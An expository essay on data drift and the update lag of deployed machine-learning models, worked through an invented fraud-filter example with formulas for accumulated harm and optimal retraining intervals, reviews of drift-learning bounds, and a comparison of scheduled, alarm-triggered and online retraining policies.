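# Drift and the update lag of deployed machine-learning models

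## Drift, update lag and update channels

A machine-learning model is a function that engineers fit to past examples and then apply to new cases, for instance to classify a message as spam or estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. It works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Sooner or later they stop doing so, because customers, prices and criminals change. Practitioners call this change drift. Engineers usually respond by collecting newer examples, fitting a new model to them, checking it and replacing the old one. This takes time, during which the old model stays in use.

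The update lag is the time from a change in the environment until a model that reflects it is making the decisions. It lasts minutes in some systems and more than a year in others. Drift is mostly a nuisance when the lag is short, but it can do a great deal of damage when the lag is long, unless somebody has a quicker way to change what the system does.

An invented example illustrates the terms in this section. An online shop handles 10,000 payments a day, and a filter approves or blocks each one. The fraudsters who attack the shop change their method from time to time.

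### Input drift and concept drift

Write x for what the filter observes about a payment and y for the right answer, fraudulent or genuine. The shop's data follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of payment occurs. P(y|x) is the probability that a payment of a given kind is fraudulent, which is the relation the filter has to get right. Input drift is a change in P(x), and concept drift is a change in P(y|x). The literature also calls input drift "virtual drift" or "covariate shift", and concept drift "real drift". *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing definitions apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, whether it comes from P(x) or P(y|x).

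Suppose the shop sees three kinds of payment. Ordinary purchases make up 9,800 of the daily 10,000, and 1% of them are fraudulent. Another 100 are for gift cards, and 1% of these are also fraudulent. The last 100 are for electronics shipped to a new address, and 99% of these are fraudulent because fraudsters currently favour that method. The filter blocks the electronics orders and approves everything else, so it is wrong on 1% of each kind, or 100 payments a day.

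If the fraudsters then increase the electronics orders from 100 to 300 a day while ordinary purchases fall to 9,600, P(x) changes. A count of orders will show the change, but the filter will still be wrong on exactly 1% of payments.

If the fraudsters instead swap methods under the original mix, gift cards become 99% fraudulent and electronics orders 1%, while the counts stay at 9,800 ordinary purchases, 100 gift cards and 100 electronics orders. The filter blocks as many orders as the day before, with the same scores. But it now misclassifies 99 gift cards and 99 electronics orders, along with the usual 98 ordinary purchases, for a total of 296 errors a day. The change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

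The filter stayed accurate despite the input drift only because it was equally accurate on every kind of payment. Barboza and colleagues give the standard counterexample of a car detector trained only on pictures of sunny days. Rain and snow do not change what a car is, but the detector may well fail in them. A shift in the inputs is therefore a reason to check performance, though often there is no loss to find. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, screened a public set of 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of its 428 input variables had shifted between the earlier and the later half, at a significance level of 0.001, but the loss of performance was absent or inconsistent. With that many records, a significance test will detect shifts far too small to matter, which probably explains part of the result.

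The opposite case, in which outcomes change but inputs do not, is more worrying. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) took 1.37 million consumer loans and changed the outcomes while leaving the applications alone. Four monitors that tracked the applications and the model's scores registered a change of exactly zero in every time window. This was almost inevitable because none of them uses outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result more as a check on the structure of such monitoring than as a discovery. In practice, a new fraud method usually leaves some trace in the inputs, and monitoring without outcomes depends on such traces. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), these methods assume that the inputs and their relation to the outcomes often change together.

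### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

In abrupt drift, the data change all at once. If fraudsters switch from electronics to gift cards overnight, the filter's daily errors jump to a higher level the next morning and stay there until the filter is corrected.

In gradual drift, the change takes weeks. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms. In one, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one accounts for a growing share of cases. In the other, which they call incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously. The difference matters little for the update lag because errors build up slowly in both, and a model that is a few weeks behind may still be nearly right.

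Recurring drift alternates between states, such as weekdays and weekends or the seasons, so an update can arrive so late that it fits the wrong state. In one set of Dasari's simulations, the pattern flips every 1,000 steps. In the slowest setting, training and deploying a new model takes 2,050 steps, so the pattern flips at least twice before the model is first used.

The lag should therefore be compared with the persistence of a change, meaning how long the change lasts before it fades or somebody reverses it. If fraudsters stop using gift cards after three weeks, a filter first trained on gift-card fraud in the sixth week is no help.

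### The stages of the update lag

Retraining starts with labels, the correct answers for past cases. The label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe their industrial partner's working system in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a paper accepted in 2017. Investigators phone the holders of a few suspicious cards each day and get those labels at once. The vast majority of transactions get a label only after several days, perhaps a month, when cardholders have had time to read their statements and the company counts undisputed transactions as genuine. Solozobov gives label delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the correct answer may not be known until the loan matures.

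The quick labels are also a skewed sample, because investigators check the payments that the model already rates as suspicious. Blocked payments are a bigger problem, because a payment that never went through cannot lead to a dispute. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as an imperfection separate from delay, called "endogenous censoring". The shop in the example would have to let through a small random sample of the electronics orders it would otherwise block to learn that they had become honest. In the example, it does this, and its labels take 30 days.

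The labels then wait for the next retraining. The retraining interval is the time between the starts of two successive retrainings, and the cadence is its inverse. If the shop retrains weekly, a new label waits three and a half days on average. Training often takes less time than this wait, for example half a day.

The deployment delay is the time between finishing a new model and replacing the old one with it, including validation, approval and rollout. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers and found that several organisations release a new model to a growing share of users in stages, usually between one and four. Even where retraining was automatic, engineers reviewed the figures and approved each promotion by hand. In the shop example, validation and approval take five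 days and the rollout takes three.

The total lag is 30 + 3.5 + 0.5 + 5 + 3 = 42 days. Retraining frequency affects only the 3.5-day average wait. If the shop retrains daily instead of weekly, that wait falls to half a day and the lag to 39 days, a reduction of about 7%.

This is easy to forget because cadence is the setting that engineers can most readily change. An engineer quoted in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, said that a team that retrains every day need not worry about stale models. Another team's training run took three to four hours, so it started each run when the last one finished. No participant reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. Daily retraining keeps a model fresh where labels arrive immediately, but at the shop, the newest labelled payment behind each day's model is 30 days old when training begins. Engineers can track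 this directly as the data age, the time since the newest labelled example in the serving model's training set.

The label delay can enter the sum twice. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) design a system in which every new model first handles a small slice of live traffic, called a canary, and takes over only if it does well there. Comparing the accuracy of two models requires labels, so the comparison can only cover cases whose labels have arrived. If the shop required such a test, it would add roughly 30 days to the 42.

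### Update channels

An update channel is any way of changing what a deployed system does. Replacing the model is one, and most systems have several.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' fraud system has five layers. The first three are security checks at the terminal, hand-written rules that block a payment outright, and hand-written rules that assign it a fraud score. The fourth is the learned model, and the fifth is the investigators. When investigators discover a new kind of fraud, they can write a rule against it, but they can only retrain the model, not edit it, because nobody can tell which part to change. Rules are faster to update mainly because a person can write one after seeing a handful of transactions, while retraining takes a large number of labelled ones.

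Hand-written scoring rules, however, catch only frauds that investigators already understand and whose pattern is simple enough to put in a few conditions. A blocklist covers even less. *Lists*, by the payment company Stripe, explains that when a merchant refunds a payment and reports it as fraudulent, the card and any associated email address go on the merchant's blocklists. Those lists miss a fraudster who uses a new card and a new email address.

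A threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a payment, is as quick to change as a list and affects every payment. But changing it doesn't change how the filter ranks payments. The shop's filter gives gift cards the same low score as ordinary purchases, so a threshold low enough to block gift cards would block ordinary purchases too. Products built on language models have two more update channels: the prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with each request) and the documents that the system retrieves for the model to use.

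Rollback restores an earlier model, which helps when the update itself was the mistake. Sadeghian and colleagues focus particularly on corrupted data. A fault upstream garbles the inputs, the error rate rises just as it would under drift, and a model that retrains on the garbled data gets worse. Rollback usually does nothing against real concept drift, because the earlier model also predates the change. An exception is recurring drift, where the old state has come back.

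The times below are rough, and the clock for the quick channels starts only when somebody has recognised the problem.

| Channel | Time to take effect | What it can change | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist entry | Minutes | The verdict on a listed card, email or address | Anything not on the list |
| Rule | Minutes to days | The verdict on all cases that fit a simple description | Patterns that involve many variables |
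| Threshold | Minutes | How suspicious a case must look before the system acts | The ranking of cases |
| Prompt or retrieved document | Minutes to days | The instructions and facts in front of a language model | What the model is able to do with them |
| Rollback | Minutes, if the old version is at hand | Everything that the last update changed | Changes in the world since the old version |
| Switching off | Minutes | All automated decisions | The good decisions go as well |
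| New weights (the model's fitted parameters) | Minutes to months | The whole mapping from inputs to decisions | Patterns with too few labelled examples |

Engineers often use the quick channels. Shankar and colleagues interviewed one whose model kept missing the name of the Egyptian president, which has many spellings. Fixing the model would have meant relabelling the training data, so the engineer added a rule that matches similar strings. Such patches accumulate, and another interviewee thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. They also go out of date. Stripe limits entries on its default allowlists of card fingerprints to 30 days, because a forgotten entry can let a fraudster bypass the controls.

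### From lower accuracy to accumulated harm

Accuracy is a bad measure of the damage drift does. In the transactions that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, about 0.2% were fraudulent, so a filter that approved every payment would be right about 99.8% of the time. A fraud detector could therefore stop catching any fraud and lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

A better measure starts from the excess error, which is the error of the serving model minus that of a model fitted to present conditions. The subtraction matters because some errors are nobody's fault. Even a perfectly current filter at the shop would get 100 payments wrong each day. Accumulated harm is then the excess error times the number of decisions times the cost per error, summed over the update lag:

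H = Σ (excess error on day t) × (decisions on day t) × (cost per error)

After the fraudsters' switch, the filter makes 296 errors a day, against 100 for a current model. The 196 extra errors are an excess error of 1.96%. Half of them are missed frauds and half are honest customers the filter turns away. Suppose a missed fraud costs the shop $80 and a lost sale costs it $10, an average of $45. The harm is then 0.0196 × 10,000 × $45 = $8,820 a day, or $370,440 over the 42 days. Daily retraining would shorten the lag to 39 days and save $26,460.

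Now suppose an investigator phones a few cardholders, works out what is happening, and after four days adds a rule that holds gift-card orders for inspection. If inspectors stop nine in ten of the extra frauds, the daily harm, excluding the inspectors' wages, falls to $1,764. Four days at the full rate and 38 at the lower one total $102,312, a 72% reduction, even though the model is just as stale and its replacement arrives no sooner.

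The formula is crude because it assumes that errors are independent and equally costly each day, which is wrong when early mistakes make later ones more expensive. But it separates two situations that an accuracy chart would not distinguish. Sustained harm consists of costly errors that continue through most or all of the update lag because nothing quicker corrects them. Without the rule, all the shop's losses are sustained harm. With the rule, the missed frauds mostly stop after four days, but honest customers' electronics orders are still blocked, at a cost of $980 a day for the full 42 days. A rule to let these orders through would be just as quick to write, but the investigator has less reason to think of it because customers who go to another shop do not file disputes.

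## How much error a delay costs

In the shop example, the fraudsters changed their method once, and the excess error stayed at 1.96% until a new model arrived. More often, the world keeps changing while engineers prepare the replacement, so a new model is already somewhat out of date on its first day. The extra error from a delay depends on how quickly errors build up as the model's data age and on whether the changes last.

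### Mean age and the best retraining interval

Suppose that a model's excess error grows by r for every day of data age. Let L be the age of its newest labelled example on the day it takes over, which covers labelling, training, approval and rollout. Engineers retrain every P days, so each model serves for P days. Its data are L days old on the first day and L + P days old on the last, and the average is halfway between:

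mean excess error = r(L + P/2)

This is simple arithmetic, not a published result, and it assumes that error grows linearly. That assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because it can hold for the average over many models even when each model's error rises in jumps. Suppose abrupt changes arrive at random, one every 20 days on average, and each adds 2 percentage points of error to any model that predates it. The average error then grows by 0.1 percentage points a day.

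If r = 0.1 point, the pipeline takes L = 38 days (the shop's takes 38.5) and retraining is monthly (P = 30), the mean excess error is 0.1 × (38 + 15) = 5.3 points. Halving the retraining interval lowers it to 4.55 points, while halving the pipeline's length lowers it to 3.4. Cutting one day from the pipeline reduces the error as much as cutting two days from the interval, because only half of the interval counts towards the average age.

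Retraining also costs money. Let c be the cost of one retraining and v the daily cost of one point of excess error. The shop then pays c/P a day for retraining and vr(L + P/2) a day for errors. Lengthening the interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is smallest where the derivative with respect to P is zero, which means −c/P² + vr/2 = 0, or:

best interval = √(2c/(vr))

The textbook formula for how much stock a shop should order at a time has the same form. The best interval does not depend on L, so a slow pipeline is no reason to retrain more or less often. L still adds to the daily cost, which at the best interval is √(2cvr) + vrL. Changing the retraining interval does not affect the second term.

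At the shop, one point of excess error means 100 wrong decisions a day at $45 each, so v is $4,500, and each extra day of the model's age adds $450 to the daily cost. If a retraining costs $3,600, it is best to retrain every four days. Retraining then costs $900 a day, and the errors that build up between retrainings cost the same. The pipeline costs another $17,100 a day, about 90% of the total.

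Rough estimates of c and r are enough to choose the retraining interval. Retraining every eight days instead of four raises the $1,800 cost to $2,250, a small increase compared with the cost of the pipeline. Cutting approval from five days to two would save $1,350 a day if the shorter check doesn't let bad models through. The formula treats L and P as independent, but if the same few people approve every model, retraining more often may create a queue and make L longer.

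### Noise against drift

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model trained on perfectly fresh data has no excess error. In practice, a model needs many examples, and collecting more of them means using older ones. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes this trade-off for examples that arrive one at a time, where the probability of any event can change by at most D from one example to the next.

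Someone who trains on the last n examples faces two errors. The statistical error comes from having a finite sample and is of order √(d/n). Here d is the complexity of the model family, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The drift error comes from using old examples. The oldest is about n steps old and each step can add D, so this error is of order nD. Together:

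error is at most of order √(d/n) + nD

A longer window reduces the first term, √(d/n), and increases the second, nD. Up to a constant factor, their sum is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at a window of n = (d/D²)^(1/3) examples, where each term is (dD)^(1/3).

If, for illustration, the unstated constants are one, d is 10 and D is 0.0000001, then at 10,000 payments a day the distribution changes by up to 0.001 a day. The best window holds 100,000 payments, or ten days' worth, and each error term is 0.01, for a total error of 0.02. This error remains even if every label arrives immediately and the shop updates its model after every payment.

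A better algorithm would not help much when the labels are noisy. Mazzetto and Upfal credit the cube-root rate for classifiers to Long (1998) and note that it is tight. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the same rate, with k in place of d and a matching lower bound, for estimating how often each of k possible values occurs. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) explains that if every label is correct and some model in the family is always exactly right, the error falls to about √(dD), apart from logarithmic factors. With the numbers above, that is 0.001 instead of 0.01. When labels are never wrong, one contradiction is enough to rule out a candidate model, so a much shorter window is sufficient.

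None of these bounds includes a delay. If the newest m examples have no labels yet, the window has to start m examples back, so its oldest example is n + m steps old and the bound rises by mD. The best window length stays the same because the added term does not depend on n. At the shop, a 30-day label delay covers 300,000 payments, which adds 0.03 to the earlier 0.02.

The ratio of the delay term to the drift term, mD/(nD), is m/n, so the delay term is larger once the payments waiting for labels outnumber those in the best window. It also grows faster as drift speeds up. If drift becomes eight times faster, the part of the error that depends on the window only doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04, but the delay term rises eightfold, to 0.24. These figures are for the worst case, in which every small change pushes in the same direction, so a real system would probably do better.

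The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows D. It is usually impossible to estimate, since each distribution yields only one example before it changes. Mazzetto and Upfal get round this by testing only whether a longer window would help. For classifiers, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a window containing only the latest example.
2. Compare each candidate model's error rate on the latest n examples with its rate on the latest 2n, and find the largest gap for any model in the family.
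3. If the gap is small enough for chance to explain it, double the window and repeat. The cut-off is four times a bound on the sampling error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n.
4. If the gap is larger, the distribution has changed appreciably within the last 2n examples, so keep n. Stop as well when the data run out.

With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, even though the method never estimates the drift. Step 2 can be very hard, because it requires finding the largest gap over a whole family of models. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for binary classification and linear regression. Teams with large neural networks would probably have to use a cruder method, such as training on a few different windows and comparing the results on recent labelled data. Both methods use only labelled examples for the comparison, so the mD term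 remains.

### When following a change makes things worse

Both calculations treat drift as something that accumulates. But a surge in gift-card fraud may be over before the retrained filter takes over.

The simplest case is a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed mean with variance s². Let the correlation between its value today and its value L days ago be exp(−L/T), where the correlation time T measures persistence. The rest is elementary statistics, again not taken from a particular source.

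A model that never adapts always predicts the mean, and its squared error is s² on average. A model that copies the value from L days ago has a squared error equal to the variance of today's value, plus the variance of the old one, minus twice their covariance:

s² + s² − 2s² exp(−L/T) = 2s²(1 − exp(−L/T))

The two policies are equally good when exp(−L/T) is one half, at L = T ln 2, or about 0.69T. With a longer delay, following the change is worse than ignoring it. As the delay grows, the copy's squared error approaches 2s², because the old fluctuation becomes uncorrelated with the present one and only adds to the error.

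A model can avoid this loss by predicting the mean plus a fraction b of the old value's distance from the mean, instead of copying the old value. The squared error is then s²(1 − 2b exp(−L/T) + b²). Its minimum, at b = exp(−L/T), is s²(1 − exp(−2L/T)), which is always below s². The table gives the squared errors as multiples of s² for a correlation time of 30 days.

| Delay | Copy the old value | Never adapt | Shrink towards the mean |
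|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.19 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 10 days | 0.57 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 21 days | 1.01 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 42 days | 1.51 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 90 days | 1.90 | 1 | almost 1 |

At the shop's lag of 42 days, copying the old value is about 50% worse than doing nothing, and even the best use of it gains only 6%. The threshold also helps explain a result on electricity-market data, discussed below with the bank's transaction classifier.

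In practice, engineers rarely choose b directly. Training on a window several times longer than T has a similar effect because the fluctuations partly average out. A Kalman filter, which the French electricity forecasts use, computes such weights at each step.

Shrinking is a mistake when the change is permanent. With a 42-day delay and a correlation time of 30 days, b is 0.25, so the prediction accounts for only a quarter of a lasting change until somebody revises the mean. An engineer looking at three weeks of unusual data often can't tell whether the change is permanent or temporary. A formula with only one T seems to me too simple for this problem, since most systems undergo both kinds of change.

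Seasonal patterns need separate treatment because the correlation between past and present levels turns negative as the delay grows, then recovers. Suppose demand alternates between a summer and a winter level, each at a distance s from the mean. A model that copies the level from a year ago has no error, but one that copies the level from half a year ago is always off by 2s. Its squared error is 4s², four times that of a model that never adapts and always predicts the mean.

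### Dynamic regret and delayed feedback

In online learning, a model updates after each example or small batch instead of waiting for a scheduled refit. Theorists describe this as a game in which, each round, the learner chooses its parameters, observes a loss function that gives the loss for every possible choice, and adjusts. The usual measure, regret, is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. This is a weak standard when conditions change, because every fixed choice may be bad. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may change from round to round. If that sequence is the best choice in each round, dynamic regret is the excess error added up over time.

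Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced the standard algorithm, online gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Let K be the number of rounds and A the path length, which is the total distance the comparison sequence travels. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, restate Zinkevich's bound on dynamic regret as order (1 + A)√K. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than √(K(1 + A)), and they reach that rate by running several copies of online gradient descent with different step sizes and giving more weight to those that have done well. Choosing the step size is much like choosing the training window, since large steps follow changes quickly but also follow noise.

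In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) measure change with a variation budget, here called B, which limits the sum of the largest changes in the loss function from one round to the next. For convex losses and noisy gradients, the best achievable regret over K rounds is of order B^(1/3)K^(2/3), compared with √K when the loss function does not change. With B = 1 and a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

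The average regret per round can fall to zero if B grows more slowly than K, but no algorithm can achieve this if B grows in proportion to K, as it does under steady drift. Substituting B = DK into the formula gives D^(1/3) per round, the same dependence on drift as in the calculation with training windows. An online learner therefore continues to have excess error under steady drift, however long it runs.

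Besbes and colleagues' method works only if the budget is known in advance. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) removes this requirement for learners that observe only the loss from the choices they make.

*Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where feedback arrives late. Its basic algorithm takes one gradient step for each piece of feedback, in the order it arrives, and the improved version combines several copies with different step sizes. If feedback arrives in the same order as the rounds it came from, with an average delay of m rounds, the regret is of order √(mK(1 + A)). The bound is therefore ten times larger with an average delay of 100 rounds than with a delay of one.

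Feedback that arrives out of order is harder to use, because an old gradient may pull the model back towards conditions that have since changed. In the worst case, the maximum delay replaces the average in the bound, and Wan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Fraud labels arrive out of order because investigators supply a few of them the same day.

These bounds are useful for comparing algorithms but are a poor guide to the error of a particular system. For the shop over one year, with a 30-day delay, no drift and the constants set to one, the bound on regret per payment is √(30/365), or 0.29 on a scale from zero to one. Without the delay it is about 0.0005. A fraud filter would do far better than 0.29 if there were no drift, because the bound covers even the worst sequence of losses that an adversary could choose.

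The bounds also assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to nonconvex problems by limiting how much the gradients change. It still assumes that the average change per round goes to zero, which rules out steady drift.

### Measured ageing curves

The formula r(L + P/2) is the easiest of these results to apply, but it requires errors to grow linearly with the model's age. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested how models age on 32 datasets. The models predicted the weather in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. For each dataset, the team tried ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks.

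The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. For each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year of data and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided the model's squared error by its error at training time and plotted the ratio against the model's age.

Quality degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but the error curves had very different shapes. Some stayed flat for years, while others rose gradually, no faster than a straight line. In one case a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a ridge regression trained on the same data remained accurate throughout. Some models kept a reasonable median error while their worst errors grew much larger. Several curves rose and fell with a period of 365 days, including some for flight delays and patient waiting times, where the original data showed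 no visible seasonal pattern.

If P(x, y) does not change, a fixed model has the same expected error on any date, so systematic degradation means that something in the data has changed. This makes it hard to accept, as stated, Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is separate from drift. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target variable, but the target's relation to the inputs can change even when the target itself looks stable. Their comparison does show that the same drift can severely degrade one model and barely affect another, so r depends on both the model and its data.

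Two features of the design affect how well the curves apply to other settings. The team left out abrupt changes, which probably made ageing look smoother than it is in fraud detection. They also compared each model with its own earlier performance rather than with a freshly trained model, so the ratio is not exactly the excess error. Some of the spread may come from seasons when any model would do worse.

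In one of their experiments, a neural network trained on three months of weather data had a more strongly seasonal error, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year. Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling method might well stop at a training window of a few months on such data, because the seasons look like drift. Its guarantee is relative to a bound that depends on the largest difference between today and any day in the window, and this bound doesn't account for the benefit of covering a full year.

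*Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) compares retraining at every step with retraining only when the inputs appeared to have shifted. The experiment indicates how much error a longer interval between retrainings adds, although it did not trace ageing curves. Error is measured as log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, and lower values are better.

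| Data | Loss when retraining at every step | Loss when retraining on a signal | Retrainings, relative to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift | 0.5587 | 0.5613 | 15% |
| Daily direction of a US share index fund | 0.6984 | 0.7016 | 2.0% |
| Views of a Wikipedia article | 0.6455 | 0.6377 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats, normal or abnormal | 0.1293 | 0.3224 | 1.5% |

The loss barely changed on the first three datasets. The share-index result is weak evidence because always predicting a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.693, lower than under either policy, so the model had no useful skill to lose as it aged. On the Wikipedia data, retraining about once every 37 days was slightly better than retraining daily, perhaps by chance or because daily retraining followed short-lived fluctuations. On the heartbeat data, the loss more than doubled. Shikhman attributes this to changes in the relation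 between signals and labels that monitoring the inputs could not detect, so the timing of the retrainings may have mattered as much as their number.

If the ageing pattern is curved, the formula changes only slightly, and the mean excess error becomes the average height of the ageing curve between ages L and L + P. If a model stays accurate for a year and then fails, a 38-day pipeline with monthly retraining adds no excess error, because no model in service is ever more than 68 days old.

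The opposite shape, in which excess error rises quickly and then levels off, is more troublesome. Suppose excess error levels off at 5 points, following 5(1 − exp(−age/10)) with age in days. With a pipeline delay of L = 38 days and a retraining interval of P = 30 days, the mean is 4.96 points. Halving the interval lowers it to 4.94 and halving the pipeline delay lowers it to 4.76, so neither is worth much effort. With a five-day pipeline and retraining every five days, the mean falls to 2.6 points. A team that tried only the smaller changes could wrongly conclude that speed makes no difference.

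## Retraining by schedule, by alarm or after every example

The formula for the best interval assumes that engineers retrain on a regular schedule. They could also wait for a sign that the model has got worse, or adjust the model a little after every labelled example. Published experiments have produced different results about which method works best, partly because researchers account differently for the resources that retraining uses.

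### How the policies work

A fixed schedule requires no monitoring. Engineers who can retrain a model 20 times over 10,000 payments do so every 500 payments, whether or not anything has changed.

With an error threshold, the system tracks the model's error rate on the latest labelled cases, perhaps 200 of them, and retrains the model when that rate passes a set level. Chance fluctuations will trigger retraining if the level is too low, and the model will make many avoidable errors before it is retrained if the level is too high.

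A drift detector replaces the fixed level with a statistical test. Three of the experiments below include ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data change. ADWIN usually monitors a stream of ones and zeros, for wrong and right predictions, and keeps the recent ones in a window of varying length:

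1. Add the newest result to the window, which now holds n results.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their error rates. Do this for every possible split.
3. If the difference exceeds a cut-off at any split, report drift and drop the oldest results until no split exceeds it.
4. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows while conditions are stable.

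In the basic version, the cut-off comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value by chance:

cut-off = √(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ))

Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm at each step. With δ = 0.002 and a window of 500 results split in the middle, the error rate has to change by 23.5 percentage points before ADWIN reports drift. With 10,000 results, a change of 5.8 points is enough. Testing every split of a long window would be slow, so ADWIN groups older results into larger and larger buckets and compares only whole buckets, as *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* explains.

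Some detectors monitor inputs instead of errors, which avoids the wait for labels. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested three of them on eight tasks in which a model gives a set of candidate answers. All three detected a shift on every task, but the size of the shift correlated only weakly (at most 0.19) with the fall in coverage, the share of cases in which the set contained the right answer. Quarterly retraining raised coverage by 18.9 percentage points on one badly affected task, but only from 0% to 2.2% on another.

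The remaining policy is online learning, here with an update after every labelled example, so there is no separate decision about when to retrain.

### A simulation with 3,933 runs

Dasari's study of August 2026 compares never retraining with retraining on a schedule, when the error crosses a threshold, or when the ADWIN drift detector raises an alarm. It tests each policy twice, once with a model that changes only when retraining finishes, and once with a model that also updates after every example.

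The study mainly uses artificial streams of 10,000 examples with ten input variables and a yes-or-no label. Halfway through each stream, the labeling rule changes suddenly, changes gradually over 1,000 steps, or starts alternating between two versions. It also uses streams of 50,000 real records from LUFlow, a collection of network traffic that includes attacks, and from the US lender LendingClub, where the task is to predict loan defaults.

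Each policy can retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. Training and deploying a new model takes 11, 105 or 520 steps in the main runs, and 3 or 2,050 in additional ones. The old model stays in service during this time, and no other retraining can start. The table gives average accuracy after the drift on the artificial streams.

| Policy | Frozen, abrupt drift | Frozen, gradual drift | Frozen, recurring drift | Updated after every example, all patterns |
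|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 77.2% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 77.2% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 77.4% |

When the model updated after every example, the retraining policy made no practical difference. Dasari made 54 comparisons, covering every pair of policies for each drift pattern and dataset, and decided in advance that a difference would matter only if it exceeded both 2 percentage points and half a standard deviation. No difference met that standard, and the nine that were statistically significant were all below 1.5 points. On the LendingClub data, never retraining was slightly better than retraining on a schedule (71.5% against 70.2%), because each full retraining used a small recent sample and discarded what the model had learned. Even a latency of 2,050 steps had no measurable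 effect.

With frozen models, 44 of the 54 differences mattered. This count slightly overstates how much the choice of policy matters, since half of the comparisons are with never retraining, which is easy to beat. But at least 17 of the other 27 differences mattered too. On the artificial streams, the schedule beat the error threshold by 8.6 points under abrupt drift and 9.8 under gradual drift, and it beat ADWIN by 9.0 under abrupt drift and 16.0 under gradual drift. All four differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On LUFlow, the schedule beat ADWIN by 27 points under abrupt drift, although there were only three versions of that stream.

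The ranking reversed under recurring drift, where the rule switched every 1,000 steps. An alarm tends to go off soon after each switch, while a schedule matches the switches only by chance. The error threshold did 4.1 points better than the schedule, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.14), so it is only weak evidence that alarms do better here.

### Why the alarms failed

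The error threshold used up its retraining budget before the drift. With frozen models and the shortest of the three main latencies, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none afterwards. The three budgets also average 11.7, so it must have used the full budget every time. Accuracy after abrupt drift was 49.3%, about the same as with no retraining.

The settings probably explain much of this. Dasari measured a normal error rate of 23.8% and set the threshold at 27%, over a window of 200 examples. But the error rate in a window that size has a standard error of about 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal, and roughly one window in seven would exceed it by chance. Dasari also tried 35% during calibration, but preferred settings that detected the drift quickly. At 35%, false alarms would be rare, and abrupt drift, which pushed the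 frozen model's error to about 51%, should still trigger retraining. So the comparison may reflect this threshold more than thresholds in general.

ADWIN had the opposite problem: under gradual drift, it used only 30% of its budget with frozen models. Dasari gives its window size as 500. If this was a maximum, the cut-off formula explains the result. If the error rate rises steadily from 24% to 50% over 1,000 steps, the older and newer parts of a 500-step window differ by only 6.5 points, far below the required 23.5. Abrupt drift produces a difference of about 26 points, just above the threshold, and some of the simulated streams produced no alarm. A window with 5,000 results from before the drift and 500 from after it would need a difference of only 13 points, so ADWIN might have done much better with a longer window.

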